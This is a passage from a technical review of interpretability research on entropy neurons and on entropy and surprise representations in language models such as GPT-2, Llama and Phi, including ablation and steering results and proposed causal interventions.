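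Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through the normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it. Freezing the divisor blocks only the path through the normalisation, so the result supports a claim about that path as well as about the neurons' influence.

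About 80% of the effect ran through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

Entropy neurons are most active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, in which the model can predict each token with great confidence. When they held one entropy neuron down to its average activation from the first half, entropy in the copy fell by up to 70%. On web text with naturally repeated phrases, the drop was up to 20%. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong, so it seems to work as a hedge.

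The researchers traced the mechanism one step further back, to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. When they disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level on unrepeated text.

The neuron's effect would appear in an entropy profile as a rise at the last layer, even though the neuron adds no particular candidate token. Earlier layers could cause similar rises because the logit lens usually applies the same normalisation to their output.

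Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that can change the entropy by moving the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of tokens in the training text. These neurons act on the logits directly and favour some tokens over others. A researcher who sees only the entropy can't tell which kind of neuron changed it.

### Later tests of entropy neurons

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the path by replacing the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalisation steps with a fixed number and fine-tuning the model to adapt. The entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts.

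The models still predicted text almost as well. Without normalisation, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.76 on web text, compared with 2.74 for a version fine-tuned with normalisation. The mechanism isn't essential to good average performance, but it might still matter for rare mistakes. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 instead of 2.5 because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny share of passages. Losing the mechanism could cause that overconfidence, but so could unfamiliar tokens, since the problem disappeared when Baroni and colleagues filtered out passages containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

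In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons lacked the unusually large weights that had helped identify them in GPT-2. The paper also qualifies the claim that entropy neurons don't change the ranking of possible next tokens. Each prompt contains a false statement followed by the beginning of the same statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", answer "France" from memory, or give another answer.

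Disabling 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 made it switch to copying the prompt in 2.5% of the cases where its answer had come from neither the prompt nor memory, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were disabled. Among answers from memory, 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The model always chose its most probable token, and shrinking all the logits by the same factor can't change which token that is, so the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effect on the logits or from fixed biases that the normalisation doesn't rescale.

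Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the effect is consistent across models, but the results of their comparison with random neurons are less uniform. The overall switching rate was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only at the 91st in Mistral-7B and between the 92nd and 93rd in Pythia-1.4B.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) extends the ablations to question answering. Disabling the top 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of generated answers on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about supplied passages, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. Together these studies are good evidence that entropy neurons influence entropy in many models, but the mechanism is best established in GPT-2.

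### An entropy representation that barely affects entropy

A model can also represent its own entropy without using that representation to set its entropy. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for representations of entropy and surprise in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Surprise here measures how low a probability the model had assigned, one step earlier, to the latest token in the text.

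They sorted activations into bins by the entropy of the model's next prediction and averaged each bin to get a centroid for each level of entropy. The centroids lay in order along a curve. They did the same for surprise. To test whether either representation affects the output, they steered the model on new text by shifting its activations in the direction from the overall average to one centroid at a time.

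| | Towards entropy centroids | Towards surprise centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | 4–20 | 0–39 |
| Size of the push, relative to the centroid's distance from the average | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Test texts | 8 chats, 8 web passages | 10 for each level of starting entropy |
| Change in output entropy | 0.04 nats on chats, 0.06 on web text | Roughly as large as the range of the targets |

The entropy targets ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If output entropy had followed them exactly, its slope against the targets would have been 1, but it was 0.011 on chats and 0.035 on web text. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it.

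The contrast is large, but the two experiments differ in setup. The entropy steering was stronger at each layer but stopped at layer 20, while the surprise steering continued to layer 39. Asvin G. and Lindsey also report that the centroids rearrange abruptly around layer 20 when the model reads its own chat responses, so steering entropy beyond that point might have had a larger effect. They also steered web text towards centroids taken from chats, although they found that the model represents entropy along different directions in the two settings. Running both experiments on the same layers and texts would show how much of the difference is real.

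The evidence that entropy can be decoded from activations is also incomplete. An ordered curve of averages shows that activations vary with entropy, but individual activations may be scattered widely around it. A probe's accuracy on held-out text would measure how well a single activation predicts entropy.

If the result holds up, it clearly shows that information can be extractable but have little effect on the quantity it describes. A probe for entropy at layer 15 could work well without finding the cause of the model's confidence.

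Asvin G. and Lindsey appended different single tokens to the same text and found that the next prediction had higher entropy after unexpected tokens than after expected ones. When the base model continued web text at a low sampling temperature, entropy fell steadily because the model kept sampling unsurprising tokens. At a temperature of 1, entropy stayed roughly flat. Falling entropy over a reasoning trace may therefore reflect predictable wording instead of progress towards an answer.

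Entropy also depends on who wrote the text. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own responses than on those of any other model, and in models of around 70 billion parameters the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. Comparing entropies on answers from different sources can therefore partly measure how familiar each source's writing is to the model.

### Following information along a path

The same paper tests whether a different ability depends on these representations. The model answered a question and then had to report whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. For five topics where the researchers had written the opening, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had. The researchers then replaced the question's stored keys and values with those of a question that matched the planted opening. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01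 for the other four. The replacement had this effect even after the answer was complete, so the model must attend to the question again when it reports who wrote the opening.

To find out which directions carried this information, Asvin G. and Lindsey calculated how the replacement changed each layer's attention output. They split this change into a part along the entropy and surprise centroids and a part orthogonal to them. Adding only the part along the centroids did not change the verdict, while adding only the orthogonal part reproduced the whole effect.

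The centroids span a small part of the activation space, so most subspaces of that size would probably have failed to flip the verdict. The remaining directions did flip it, which is more informative because it shows that the verdict doesn't need the entropy and surprise directions. A model's entropy can therefore respond to a planted opening while its explicit report about that opening depends on information carried in other directions.

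### Interventions that would test a trajectory

Reading an entropy trajectory as information flow amounts to a causal hypothesis, and different hypotheses call for different interventions:

| Reading | Intervention | Result that would support the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy fell at layer 20 because that layer supplied the answer | Replace the layer's update with one from a similar prompt that has a different answer | The model gives the other prompt's answer |
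| Entropy rose because a layer added candidates | Recalculate the entropy with the previous layer's normalisation divisor | Most of the rise remains |
| Entropy fell during a solution because the model made progress | Replace the steps so far with equally predictable text that makes no progress | Entropy no longer falls |
| An unexpected token raised entropy through the surprise representation | Add the token but hold the representation at its low-surprise value | Entropy no longer rises |

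Replacing a layer's update tests more than skipping the layer, which is what Ali and colleagues did, because skipping removes all of the layer's effects at once. If layer 20 supplied the answer, inserting its update should produce a particular answer. If the layer only adjusted the model's confidence, the update should make the model more or less certain of the answer it already had.

The last intervention in the table would complete the evidence that unexpected tokens raise entropy through the surprise representation. Steering shows that changing this representation can change entropy, but an unexpected token might normally raise entropy through some other mechanism.

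*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes a removal test for Pythia-410M. It takes the main direction of variation in the value vectors, which carry the content that attention moves between positions, and orients it to correlate with the model's entropy. The test finds this direction on 200 prompts, removes it on 300 others, and compares the effect with removing random directions. Using separate prompts guards against overfitting, but removing the main direction will usually shorten the vectors much more than removing a random one. As with amnesic probing, a fair control would remove an unrelated direction that shortens the vectors by a similar amount.
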